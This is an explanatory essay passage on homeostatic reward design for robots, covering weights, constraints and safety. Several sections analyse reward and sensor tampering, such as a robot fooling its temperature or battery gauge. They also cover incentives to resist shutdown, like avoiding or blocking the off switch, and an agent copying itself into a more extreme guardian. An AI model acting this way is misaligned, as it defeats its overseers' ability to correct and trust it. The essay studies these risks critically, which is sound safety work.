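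The bandit study is much weaker evidence for a world model, because an agent could do well with a simple habit, such as trying another arm after two failures in a row. A better test would be to give a trained agent new information and check whether it changes its plans before suffering any consequences. For example, if a kitchen robot with a world model sees someone carry its dock upstairs, it should go upstairs the next time it needs to charge, while a robot that relies on habit would go to the old place first.

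It is also doubtful whether any of this amounts to curiosity. Candia-Rivera contrasts curiosity methods with rewards based on internal condition, which continue to affect behaviour when there is nothing new to find. In their 2025 review, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin call the two complementary and suggest adding intrinsic motivation to help homeostatic agents explore. This is more cautious than expecting curiosity to emerge from homeostasis by itself.

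A hungry agent that searches for food explores as a means to an end. Hull's theory couldn't explain the curiosity of rats and monkeys, which explored even without a need like hunger. The bandit agent had little reason to do the same, since it usually did best to rest once its energy was above the set point. In a more complicated world, a well-fed agent might learn to explore because knowing where food is could save it later. To test this, researchers would have to keep an agent's needs satisfied and see whether it still explored.

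## Choosing set points and weights, and getting useful work

A simulated agent can rest once it has eaten without causing any harm, but a kitchen robot that rests once it has charged won't wash the dishes. If all its reward comes from its body, it earns the most by staying on the charger, and more training won't change that.

The homeostatic formula shows why. When charge, motor temperature and skin are all at their set points, the drive D₀ is 0, and the total reward from then on is:

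G = −(1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

A drive is never negative, so G can't be more than 0, and a robot that stays on its dock gets exactly 0. Suppose the robot does the washing-up instead, which takes its charge 0.2 below the set point, and recharges 50 steps later. With the drive equal to the squared deviation and γ at 0.99, it loses 0.04 points when its charge falls and regains only 0.024, after discounting, when it recharges. A better learning algorithm would only make the robot learn sooner to stay on the dock.

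The simulated agents that learned to walk, fight and build shelters did so because their worlds didn't supply everything they needed in one place. Putting the kitchen robot's charger and cooling fan in different rooms would make it walk between them, but wouldn't make it wash dishes. To get useful work, a designer has to reward the work or make the robot's needs depend on it, and decide how much weight to give the robot's bodily needs.

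### What to count, and how much

A designer first chooses the variables. Anything left out has no effect on the robot's pain or pleasure, so a robot with no variable for its skin will reach through broken glass to save a little charge. Variables can also overlap. LeCun (2022) suggests in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a robot's pain and hunger could include excessive force, dangerous heat, high power consumption and low energy reserves. A robot that climbs the stairs would then be penalized once for the power it uses and again for the charge it loses, so energy would count for more than it would under either weight alone.

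If a robot has a single ideal charge level, every plate it washes takes it further from that ideal. An acceptable range avoids this. Berto and colleagues describe earlier robots by Cynthia Breazeal and others, whose controllers classed each drive as too low, acceptable or too high. If any charge from 40 to 90 per cent is acceptable, a kitchen robot can work within that range without penalty, but it still has no reason to work.

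The bottom of the range depends on the building. The trip to the dock might use 2 per cent of the battery in a small flat and 25 per cent in a large warehouse, so a warehouse robot that turned back at 20 per cent would run out of charge on the way. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) mentions artificial hormone systems that let a robot tolerate larger energy deficits where energy is plentiful. A designer could similarly set the bottom of the range to twice the charge that recent trips to the dock have used. The same rule would then give a different number in each building, although the robot would need to make a few successful trips first.

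The weights determine how much battery charge the robot will give up to avoid a scratch. Suppose the designer adds up the squared deviations from the set points, with a weight of 1 for the battery and 4 for the skin. A scratch with a deviation of 0.1 then adds 0.04 to the total, as much as losing 20 per cent of the charge from a full battery. When the battery is half empty, losing only about 4 per cent adds the same amount. The trade-off therefore changes with the charge level, and the designer should check that the robot's choices make sense both when the battery is nearly full and when it is nearly empty.

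For a real battery, physics determines how fast the need grows. For an artificial need, such as a need to see new things, the designer has to choose the rate. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for such settings automatically. The simulated agent had four needs: to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and open or close things. Each need had a weight, a growth rate and an amount of relief, so a reward consisted of twelve numbers. Metoyer generated 240 combinations, half with an evolutionary method and half at random, tested them on two puzzles, and then tried the best of each half on a third.

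On the new puzzle, the agent learned more with the evolved reward than with the random one, a novelty bonus or the task reward alone, but it solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. It succeeded in all 20 with three needs that Metoyer had designed by hand. For this puzzle, one was a general need to explore, and the other two responded only to picking up the key and opening the locked door. On one of the original puzzles, where all three hand-designed needs responded to general events, the evolved reward did better. Tuning the numbers helped on the new puzzle, but not as much as knowing which events mattered.

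All three evolved finalists also scored lower when Metoyer retested them with new random seeds than they had in the search, probably because the search had favoured rewards that had scored well by chance. In the evolved reward that Metoyer selected, only the need for new views grew back, so the agent was rewarded for its first pickup in each attempt but not for later ones. That may suit a short puzzle, but a kitchen robot with such a need would get no reward for picking up plates after the first.

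### Deliver first or charge first?

A delivery robot has a parcel and 30 per cent charge. If it delivers the parcel now, it earns 10 points but has a 10 per cent chance of running flat on the way back. If it charges first, it won't run flat, but the parcel will be late and earn only 6 points. The robot also gets a homeostatic reward for its battery, multiplied by a weight w. Its drive is now 0.49 (the square of 0.7), and would be 0 with a full battery and 1 with a flat one. To keep the sums simple, there is no discounting, and the simulation ends if the battery goes flat. The expected totals are:

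Deliver first: 10 + 0.9 × 0.49w − 0.1 × 0.51w = 10 + 0.39w

Charge first: 6 + 0.49w

Delivering first is better as long as w is below 40:

| Weight on the battery | Deliver first | Charge first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.1 | 9.9 | Deliver |
| 40 | 25.6 | 25.6 | Equal |
| 200 | 88 | 104 | Charge |

In a warehouse, a robot with a flat battery has to wait for a worker to bring a spare. If that is as bad as two late parcels, the right weight is about 8, and the robot should deliver first. At a disaster site, nobody may be able to reach the robot. If losing it would also mean losing the next 20 deliveries, the right weight is about 200, and the robot should charge first. A robot at the disaster site with the warehouse weight would accept a risk of running flat of up to 50 per cent, while a warehouse robot with the disaster weight would turn back whenever the risk was above 2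 per cent.

Even a separate weight for each site may not be enough. If the parcel contained insulin, worth 100 points if delivered on time and nothing if late, the robot should deliver it first even with a weight of 200.

A simulation that continued after the battery went flat would capture some of the difference between the sites without a new weight. The warehouse robot would regain its lost points when the worker arrived, and the robot at the disaster site never would. But the reward would still leave out the worker's time, because the bodily variables don't measure it. The weight has to make up for such losses, which vary from site to site.

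Designers mostly find weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind eight publications described their reward design, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the quantities measured until the car drove acceptably. *LiveTune* (2023) lets a designer change such settings during training. *LiveTune* also cites a finding by Booth and colleagues that poor rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid often came from wrong assumptions about where the food was in relation to the water. A designer who misjudges the distance from the dock to the sink could write a poor reward for the same reason.

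It may be easier to ask people which behaviour they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tests a score that compares an expert's preferences between examples of behaviour with those implied by each candidate reward. Suppose a warehouse manager would have the robot deliver first at a 10 per cent risk of a flat battery but charge first at a 30 per cent risk. The weight must then be between about 13 and 40. The manager doesn't have to think about squared deviations, but would have to answer again for the disaster site.

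Automatic adjustment can help when the robot itself changes. Yoshida describes a system by Konidaris and Barto that balances needs such as protein, fat and water by adjusting the reward to the agent's condition. Such a system wouldn't help with the two sites, because the robot's condition is the same at both.

### Four ways to add work

The delivery robot's reward is the sum of a task reward and a bodily reward. Adding the two is the simplest method and gives the learner feedback on both. When the robot moves to a new place, the bodily reward can stay the same, but the designer may have to rewrite the task reward and reconsider the weight between them. If nobody does, the result is often fairly harmless. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) point out in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* that a reward for food never occurs where there is no food. A robot rewarded for washing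 dishes gets nothing for them in a house without dishes, so only the bodily reward is left and the robot goes back to its charger.

A designer can instead treat the body's needs as **limits**. The robot maximises its task reward, provided that it runs flat on no more than, say, 1 per cent of trips. This is close to Ashby's original idea of keeping essential variables within bounds. A standard way to learn under such a limit is to charge the robot a price λ for each violation and adjust the price as it learns:

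λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

Here c is the measured rate of violations, d is the limit, and η sets how fast λ changes. If the robot runs flat on 3 per cent of trips, λ rises and the robot becomes more cautious, and if it never runs flat, λ falls. In the delivery example, λ would serve as the weight w, and the same rule could settle on different values in buildings with short and long aisles.

This keeps the reward more independent of the environment than a sum does, because the robot finds the weight itself. Limits are also easier to choose than weights, since a motor's manufacturer publishes its maximum temperature, whereas setting a weight means deciding how many parcels the motor is worth. Someone still has to decide that 1 per cent is acceptable in the warehouse, and perhaps 0.1 per cent at the disaster site.

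Limits have their own drawbacks. The robot will break them while it learns. Below the limit it has no reason to spare its body, so it may run its motors one degree under the maximum temperature all day. If a building has no charger, the robot can't satisfy a battery limit, and the penalty keeps rising until it stops doing its tasks. A strict limit can also prevent a worthwhile sacrifice, such as using the last of the battery to carry someone out of a flood.

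Work can also become a need with its own set point. The robot might have a variable for unwashed dishes, or one for approval that rises when the owner praises the robot and then slowly falls. Breazeal's robots had drives for social contact and stimulation, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest extending the homeostatic framework to human motivations beyond the physiological ones.

The robot then switches between work and charging without a separate rule, just as it does between cooling and charging. Suppose the work variable is 0.5 from its set point, and n = 4 and m = 2 as before. When the battery is 0.2 below full, the robot earns far more by working than by charging. When the battery is 0.7 below full, reducing the work deficit by 0.1 earns only 0.035 points, while charging by 0.1 earns 0.112. The need for work can also be satisfied, so a robot that has had enough praise has no reason to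 keep seeking more from its owner.

The formula stays the same everywhere, but the reward no longer depends only on the robot's body, because something has to measure the dishes or the approval. Approval transfers better than a dish count, since an owner can press a button in any house, and a learned reward model might score the work when nobody is there. The designer also has to choose how fast the need for approval grows. The robot sits idle if the need grows too slowly. If it grows while the family is on holiday, the robot can't reduce it, and the large deficit will weaken the reward for charging, as a jammed joint would.

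Finally, the designer can leave the reward purely bodily and make the robot **earn its energy**. Suppose the dock supplies 1 per cent of charge for each plate washed. Washing a plate uses 0.5 per cent, and the robot uses another 10 per cent a day for everything else. It must then wash 20 plates a day to keep its charge steady. Because the reward function needs no rewriting, this is the only one of the four methods that keeps it fully independent of the environment.

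But the dock now has to recognise a clean plate, and the charge it gives for each one has to suit the household. If the family uses 60 plates a day, the robot has no reason to wash more than 20 of them once its battery is full. If they use only 10, its charge falls by 5 per cent a day even if it washes them all. The robot could also get more charge by washing clean plates from the cupboard, or avoid the work by finding an ordinary socket. This method specifies the task through the dock instead of the reward, much as the rules of a survival game specify what its players must learn.

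Combining limits on the body with a task reward looks like the best choice for most working robots. It lets the robot work whenever it safely can, and the numbers the designer has to supply have a clear meaning. A need for approval may suit a household robot better, because its tasks are varied and its owner is usually nearby.

### Fixed costs

Some researchers have proposed bodily signals as part of a much more general AI system. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described an agent that tries to minimise its "discomfort", which is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a learned prediction of future costs. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum:

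IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Each term measures one thing about the state s. Besides pain and hunger, the terms could include a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, and pleasure in human company or praise. The agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses those with the lowest expected cost. It could therefore avoid a hot pan without touching it first, if its model predicted the heat.

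LeCun argues that specifying an objective is easier than programming behaviour, and more robust because the agent can adapt when its surroundings change. The intrinsic terms must never change, through learning or outside interference, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the fixed costs. LeCun (2023) kept the fixed cost and the configurator in later slides on "objective-driven AI".

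This is a sophisticated version of adding bodily and task rewards together. It reuses the same bodily terms everywhere and lets the weights vary, as the two delivery sites require. But fixing the terms guarantees little if the weights can change. If the configurator set the weight on damage to zero during an urgent delivery, the pain term would remain but have no effect. Something also has to train the configurator to use different weights at a disaster site than in a warehouse.

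### Rewards adjusted by users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton leave the choice of weights largely to users. They argue that AI agents should learn from *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of actions in the world, because human experts who judge an action in advance may miss good strategies they don't understand. Their examples of grounded signals include exam results, energy consumption, hunger, and pleasure or pain.

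"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that an agent pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to meet the need for an AI that users can direct. It proposes a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. A little human feedback could guide a lot of learning from measured signals.

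For the delivery robot, the signals would be battery charge, damage and parcels delivered. If warehouse staff complained about having to rescue it, the network would increase the weight on battery charge. This could work well, because the complaints provide information about workers' time that the robot can't get from its body. At a disaster site, though, the first complaint might come after the robot was lost.

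Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that adjusting the mixture of reward signals can't help if every possible mixture is bad. He imagines a system that chooses weights for 100 signals and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If designers add a rule against one such trick, the agent tends to find another.

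The kitchen robot that knocks over a toddler without damaging itself is a simple case of the same problem. Even if its reward combined charge, motor temperature, skin damage and clean dishes, no choice of weights would penalise the accident.

Silver and Sutton have a partial answer. Their network could use everything the robot observes, including camera images, so it might learn from the parents' reaction that the accident was bad. Byrnes says that the proposal is vague and that the 100-signal version is only one reading of it. But Byrnes also argues that an agent could manipulate the feedback, and this objection applies however flexible the network is. Silver and Sutton accept that their method doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

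The objection is more serious for more capable robots. Byrnes agrees that developers can now train an agent, see what it does wrong and correct it by changing its reward, and expects this to keep working for some time. The owner of a present-day kitchen robot, for example, can usually switch it off and adjust the weights. This approach would fail with an agent that could foresee the correction and plan around it. Byrnes had already warned in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that hunger and pain could give a more capable system a reason to resist human control.

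In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. A companion guide, *Reward Function Design*, collects ideas for such a field. In the discussion below the guide, Byrnes accepts that some settings will be very hard to predict without trial and error, just as people differ in the strength of their innate drives and do badly at either extreme. But Byrnes wants researchers to first find a family of reward functions that contains at least some good ones. For the kitchen robot, that would mean finding a way to make the reward depend on the toddler before tuning the reward's weights.

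## Tampering, shutdown and care for others

Even if a robot's reward depended on the toddler, the robot would receive it as a number and might find a way to raise that number without making the toddler any safer. It could also reduce its own pain signal without fixing the cause. A kitchen robot with overheated motors can lower the measured heat by resting until they cool or by pressing a wet cloth against the temperature sensor.

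Bodily reward also gives a robot a stake in its own survival, which could make it harder to switch off. But some researchers argue that machines with such a stake would be safer, or would even come to care about others.

### Two ways to stop the pain

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward, for instance by editing the code that turns temperature into points. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information, as the robot with the wet cloth does. An agent can also exploit a badly written reward without tampering. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer, for example, hadn't interfered with its camera or reward model.

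Animals can also tamper with their reward signals. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. They pressed it so persistently that they neglected to eat and sleep.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has a reason to tamper if it can and if tampering would increase the reward it receives. A robot that uses Q-learning has to discover tampering by accident. If its hand happens to knock a loose connector and the pain reading drops, it will value that movement more highly and repeat it. A robot that plans with a good model of its own wiring could work out how to tamper without having tried it. Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and they expected the problem to grow as agents improved. But a robot with hands may not need much ability, because it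 can reach many of its own sensors.

Under the homeostatic formula, a robot can earn more by tampering with its battery gauge than by charging. Suppose its battery is half empty, which makes its drive 0.25, and it can fully charge in 20 steps. With γ at 0.99, charging is worth about 0.21 points. If the robot instead bends a contact so that the gauge always reads full, it gets 0.25 on the next step. No behaviour can earn more, because the total reward can't exceed the starting drive. The battery will eventually run flat, but the robot loses no reward because the gauge still reads full.

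The same limit makes a false reading less tempting than many task rewards would. A robot that learned to falsify a dish count could collect endless points for dishes that don't exist. A robot that falsifies its battery reading gets 0.25 once, and making the reading go up and down earns nothing extra. If its body is already in good condition, it gains almost nothing. The gain is largest when the robot has severe damage that it can't repair, which is when its owner most needs accurate readings. The limit doesn't apply to a robot that can edit the reward function, because it could give itself a million points per step.

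A robot that learns to fool its own sensors can use the same trick wherever it goes, because it carries the sensors with it. For example, a robot that learns to bend a sensor's contact in a kitchen can do the same in a warehouse.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Everitt and colleagues point out that input tampering is less attractive when the agent relies on the same sensor for information. A robot with a false battery reading doesn't know when to charge. This hardly matters if its reward is purely bodily, but a reward for useful work gives it a reason to keep the gauge accurate. If the robot also earns an average of 0.01 points per step by washing dishes, and its battery runs out 100 steps after tampering, it loses about 0.37 points of future work. That is far more than the 0.04 it gained by tampering instead of charging. If the battery lasts 500 steps, discounting reduces the lost work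 to less than 0.01 points, and tampering gives more total reward. The same is true if the robot has a second gauge to plan with while it tampers with the first.

To prevent tampering with the reward function, a designer can have the robot use its *current* reward function to score every future it imagines. A plan to rewrite the code then looks worthless, because the current function gives no points for a higher number later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the settings itself. They worked out the best behaviour for several designs:

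| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores possible changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn which reward the user intended | Goes to the user immediately, then collects diamonds |

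The second design is risky for a kitchen robot, because the robot would protect its reward function from its owner as well as from accidents. The third seems better as long as someone is there to correct mistakes. Both designs assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions. This would be false if people inspected the function and treated the robot differently because of what they found.

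Neither design prevents the robot from using the wet cloth, because the current reward function would also receive the false reading. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing reward on the agent's *belief* about its condition, formed from everything it has seen and done. A robot that remembers applying the cloth can infer that its motors are still hot. But if a designer trains the belief only to predict future readings, it may leave out facts that no future reading would reveal. A flat battery will affect the readings when the robot stops, but a cut wire in a rarely used patch of skin might never affect them.

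These results are theoretical, and Everitt and colleagues left practical algorithms to later research. They don't expect physical protection to stop very capable agents, but sealing a household robot's sensors inside its casing is cheap and may prevent most accidental discoveries of how to tamper with them. The designer can also treat a missing signal as severe damage, so that the robot gains nothing by cutting a wire, but this can make it resist being switched off.

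### Why most goals favour staying on

A robot whose goal is to wash dishes has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't wash them while it is off. This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*, the pattern that some things, such as staying operational and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of goals.

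*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose a robot can either switch off or stay on and settle in whichever of two rooms gives more reward, and the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off is worth 0.5 on average, while the better of the two rooms is worth 0.67. With ten rooms, the best is worth 0.91 on average, and being off is best for only one reward function in eleven. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Pac-Man, in which the best policies tend to avoid dying immediately even for reward functions that have little to do with the game's score.

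The theorems describe the best possible policies, which real robots may not learn, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues were responding to sceptics such as LeCun and Zador, who argued in 2019 that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Bodily reward weakens that argument, because the designer deliberately gives the robot something like a survival instinct.

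### What being switched off is worth

Whether a homeostatic robot has a reason to resist depends on what it expects to happen if it stays on. It also depends on how its software records the off state. Suppose the owner is about to switch off one of three robots for good:

- A healthy robot has a drive of 0 and expects to stay there.
- A half-charged robot has a drive of 0.25 and expects to be fully charged in 20 steps.
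- A worn robot has a drive of 0.04 and expects it to rise to 0.25 in 20 steps and stay there.

With γ at 0.99, their expected totals are:

| | Healthy | Half-charged | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on | 0 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Off, rewards stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off, recorded as zero drive | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Off, recorded as a drive of 1 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.96 |

If rewards simply stop at shutdown, shutdown has the same value as keeping the present deviation forever. The healthy robot loses nothing, the half-charged robot loses the relief it expected, and the worn robot is better off. This is the default, because the zero reward that Martin and colleagues found for death applies even if nobody programmed it in.

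If the software resets the drive to zero when the power goes off, both robots with a deviation have a reason to seek the off switch. If the software treats the missing readings as severe damage, all three robots have a strong reason to avoid the switch. A safeguard against cut wires can therefore make a robot resist shutdown, unless the software can distinguish the owner turning it off from a lost signal.

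Suppose the owner switches off the half-charged robot on its dock and turns it back on when the battery is full. The learner experiences no time in between, so it gets the full 0.25 on its next step instead of 0.21 after a wait. This gives it an incentive to be switched off for charging or repairs. If it usually restarts with less charge than before, it has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

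The healthy robot also stops being indifferent to shutdown once it has work to do. If it earns 0.01 points per step from the dishes, staying on is worth 1 point, all of which it loses when rewards stop. For many working robots, rewards from work may be a stronger reason to resist shutdown than rewards from the body. A robot could resist simply by being in another room at bedtime, when its owner usually switches it off.

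Yoshida's survival reward, the logarithm of the chance of surviving each step, is even more sensitive to how the designer treats the off state. If being off counts as death, the chance of survival is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Even if the designer sets a minimum chance of 3 per cent, the robot loses 3.5 points for every step it is off, or about 350 in total, so almost any effort to avoid the switch is worthwhile. But if rewards stop at switch-off, or if the designer counts a safely stored robot as certain to survive, the robot can score higher by being off. In Yoshida's example, an agent with a battery level of 50 loses 0.1 points per step, or 10 points if it stays at that level forever.

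A more reliable approach is to have the robot plan as if nobody will ever switch it off, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. The value of the off state then doesn't affect its choices. But the robot also has no reason to keep its switch working, so it might cover the switch with a stack of plates.

### Does having enough make an agent safer?

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that set points make extreme behaviour less likely. The standard cautionary example in AI safety is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and treats people as obstacles because they might switch it off. An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips can stop at 100. It is also penalised for making more, which is stricter than telling it not to try too hard.

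Pihlakas would give an agent several such targets and square the deviations from them, so that extra success on one can't offset a large failure on another, just as eating twice as much doesn't remove the need to drink. Once its needs are met, the agent can stay idle and has little reason to prevent people from giving it new targets. This is true of the healthy robot above, but not of the half-charged one. Pihlakas acknowledges that a target the agent can never reach could take up all of its attention, so the agent needs some way to give up.

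One commenter on the post objected that an agent with a modest target might build a more extreme agent. For example, an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and dislikes effort could copy its own code, remove the part that makes effort unpleasant, and leave the copy to guard the bin. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of having 100 paperclips from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent.

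Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient, that making such a copy takes resources, and that the original agent would be responsible for what the copy did. A well-designed copy would also have several bounded goals. This reply is only partly convincing, because responsibility affects the agent's choices only if it affects the agent's reward. The objection identifies a real weakness, since the agent can always gain a little more certainty even when the number of paperclips is limited.

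Homeostatic reward limits how much that certainty is worth. Suppose a healthy kitchen robot has a 1 per cent chance of losing its dock and running flat for good. Removing the risk is worth at most 0.01 points. If securing the dock uses 20 per cent of its charge, which it restores 50 steps later, the robot loses about 0.016 points, so it should leave the dock alone. If the risk is 5 per cent, or if the robot can block the door without using much charge, it should act. Bounded goals therefore discourage precautions that lose the robot more reward than they protect, but they don't discourage those that lose it very little, and these might still do people a lot of harm.

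*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced eight simulated environments to test for such problems, including agents that keep maximising something they already have enough of and agents that use up shared resources. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on similar but simpler tasks, such as keeping one or more quantities near their targets. The models understood the goals and often did well for many steps, but many then drifted into ignoring the targets and maximising a single quantity.

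These failures show that describing a bounded goal to an AI isn't enough to make its behaviour bounded. They are weaker evidence about homeostatic reward, because the researchers tested existing models without training them on such a reward. The models also date from early 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may do better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that balancing several objectives is a basic skill for animals but among the hardest things for AI systems in general.

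### Could vulnerability lead to care?

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building soft robots that can be hurt and that regulate their own condition as living things do. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a group that includes Damasio, argue that this kind of vulnerability could lead machines to care for others. Their argument has roughly five steps:

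1. A robot is part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and even its ability to make decisions.
2. Some damage is irreversible, and without effort the robot will eventually reach a state from which it can't recover.
3. To survive for a long time in an unpredictable world, the robot should keep many options open and maintain control over them. Researchers call this *empowerment*.
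4. Other agents can increase or reduce those options. Over long periods, cooperation usually increases them more than conflict does, so it pays to protect others' ability to act.
5. The robot has imperfect control even over itself, so the boundary between itself and others isn't fixed. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

The first two steps are true of any physical robot, whether or not its reward reflects them. The third step is the worrying one. Turner and colleagues measure power differently but describe much the same tendency to keep options open, which they treat as a possible danger. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that such a robot might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. They don't have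 evidence for this comparison.

The fourth step supports care only for those the robot depends on. Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves call protecting others "instrumentally valuable" in this situation. A kitchen robot would have reason to look after the owner who repairs it, less reason to look after a neighbour, and almost none to look after a toddler, who can't repair anything. It might also prefer an owner who can repair it but can't reach the switch. If it later learned to repair itself, its reason to care for the owner would largely disappear.

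The fifth step could produce care that doesn't depend on usefulness, but it is the most speculative. It also favours people the robot can predict and coordinate with over those who are hard to predict, such as toddlers.

Christov-Moore and colleagues add that vulnerable agents should learn to avoid irreversible actions. They contrast taking the lid off a glass jar, which is easy to undo, with smashing the jar. But in their account, a state is terminal only for a particular agent, so a robot's caution about its own future wouldn't stop it from knocking over a toddler.

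There is better evidence that vulnerability helps machines adapt. *Need is All You Need* describes a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. Some of the digits could raise or lower the network's learning rate, so how well it recognised them affected its own ability to learn. When the relationship between images and labels kept changing, it adapted better than networks without this vulnerability, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This supports the claim about generalisation, but the experiment did not test whether vulnerability leads machines to care for others.

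### Seeing another's need and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man tested whether homeostatic agents would help each other. In their simplest experiment, based on studies of food sharing in monkeys, one simulated agent had food and its partner had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low. On each step, high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it then stayed low until the agent got food. The agent with food could eat or pass food to its partner. The run ended if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

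The researchers compared four versions of the agent with food. One responded only to its own need. Another could also see its partner's energy. A third couldn't see it, but its partner's need affected its own drive:

D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth could see its partner's energy and also had the shared drive. In 20 training runs for each version, the first two rarely passed food, and their partners starved. The two versions with the shared drive kept both agents alive much longer. The agent with only the shared drive passed food very often, probably to be safe, while the agent with both was better at passing food when its partner needed it.

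Much of this follows from the reward. An agent that responds only to its own need always does best by eating, because passing food risks letting its own energy drop. Seeing that its partner is hungry gives it no reason to share. With the shared drive, feeding a hungry partner reduces the agent's drive by about 1.5, compared with 2.9 for feeding itself when it is hungry, so it has a reason to feed itself first and then its partner.

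The experiment gave self-interest little chance to produce helping, even though the partner's death also ended the run for the agent with food. When the reward is for falls in drive, a well-fed agent loses nothing when its run ends, just as the healthy kitchen robot loses nothing when its owner switches it off.

A later experiment came closer to the mutual dependence that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe. Two agents moved around a field, and each had a 0.05 per cent chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Although either agent might later need rescuing, only agents with a shared drive learned to help. This is evidence against the idea that mutual dependence is enough to produce helping, but it isn't decisive. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the agents gave little weight to anything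 more than a few hundred steps away. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument concerns much longer periods.

They cite these experiments as support, since care appeared once one agent's need included another's. But the researchers added that connection themselves and chose its weight of 0.5, so it didn't develop from the agents' vulnerability. An earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), says more directly that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

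A real robot can't read another's needs directly, so Yoshida and Man also had agents infer them. Each agent's energy produced an "expression" of five numbers that its partner could see. An agent learned to interpret expressions by comparing its own with its own energy, then applied what it had learned to its partner. In a test where one agent had to carry food to the other, the pair survived for this many steps on average:

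| What the carrier had | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of its partner's need | 342 | 295 |
| Shared drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

To the researchers' surprise, even an untrained interpreter helped when the drive was shared, although those results varied widely. The method worked because the agents had identical bodies and expressions. A kitchen robot can't learn what a toddler's cry means by monitoring its own battery, so its designer would have to train it on people. Its reward would then no longer be purely bodily, because it would depend on cameras, microphones and a model of human distress. It could also fail in a home where people express distress differently from the people it was trained on.

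The designer would also have to choose a much larger weight. Suppose the robot could save someone in a flooded house only by destroying itself, and both its destruction and the person's death count as a drive of 1. With a weight of 0.5, the robot loses 1 point by saving the person and 0.5 by letting them drown. The rescue scores better only if the weight is above 1, and most people would want it far above 1.

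A robot that shares a person's distress has another reading to tamper with. If it judges a toddler's distress from the toddler's face, it can lower the reading by comforting the toddler or by pointing its camera at the wall. To prevent such tampering, the robot would have to keep its estimate of the distress high after looking away, until it had evidence that the toddler was all right.
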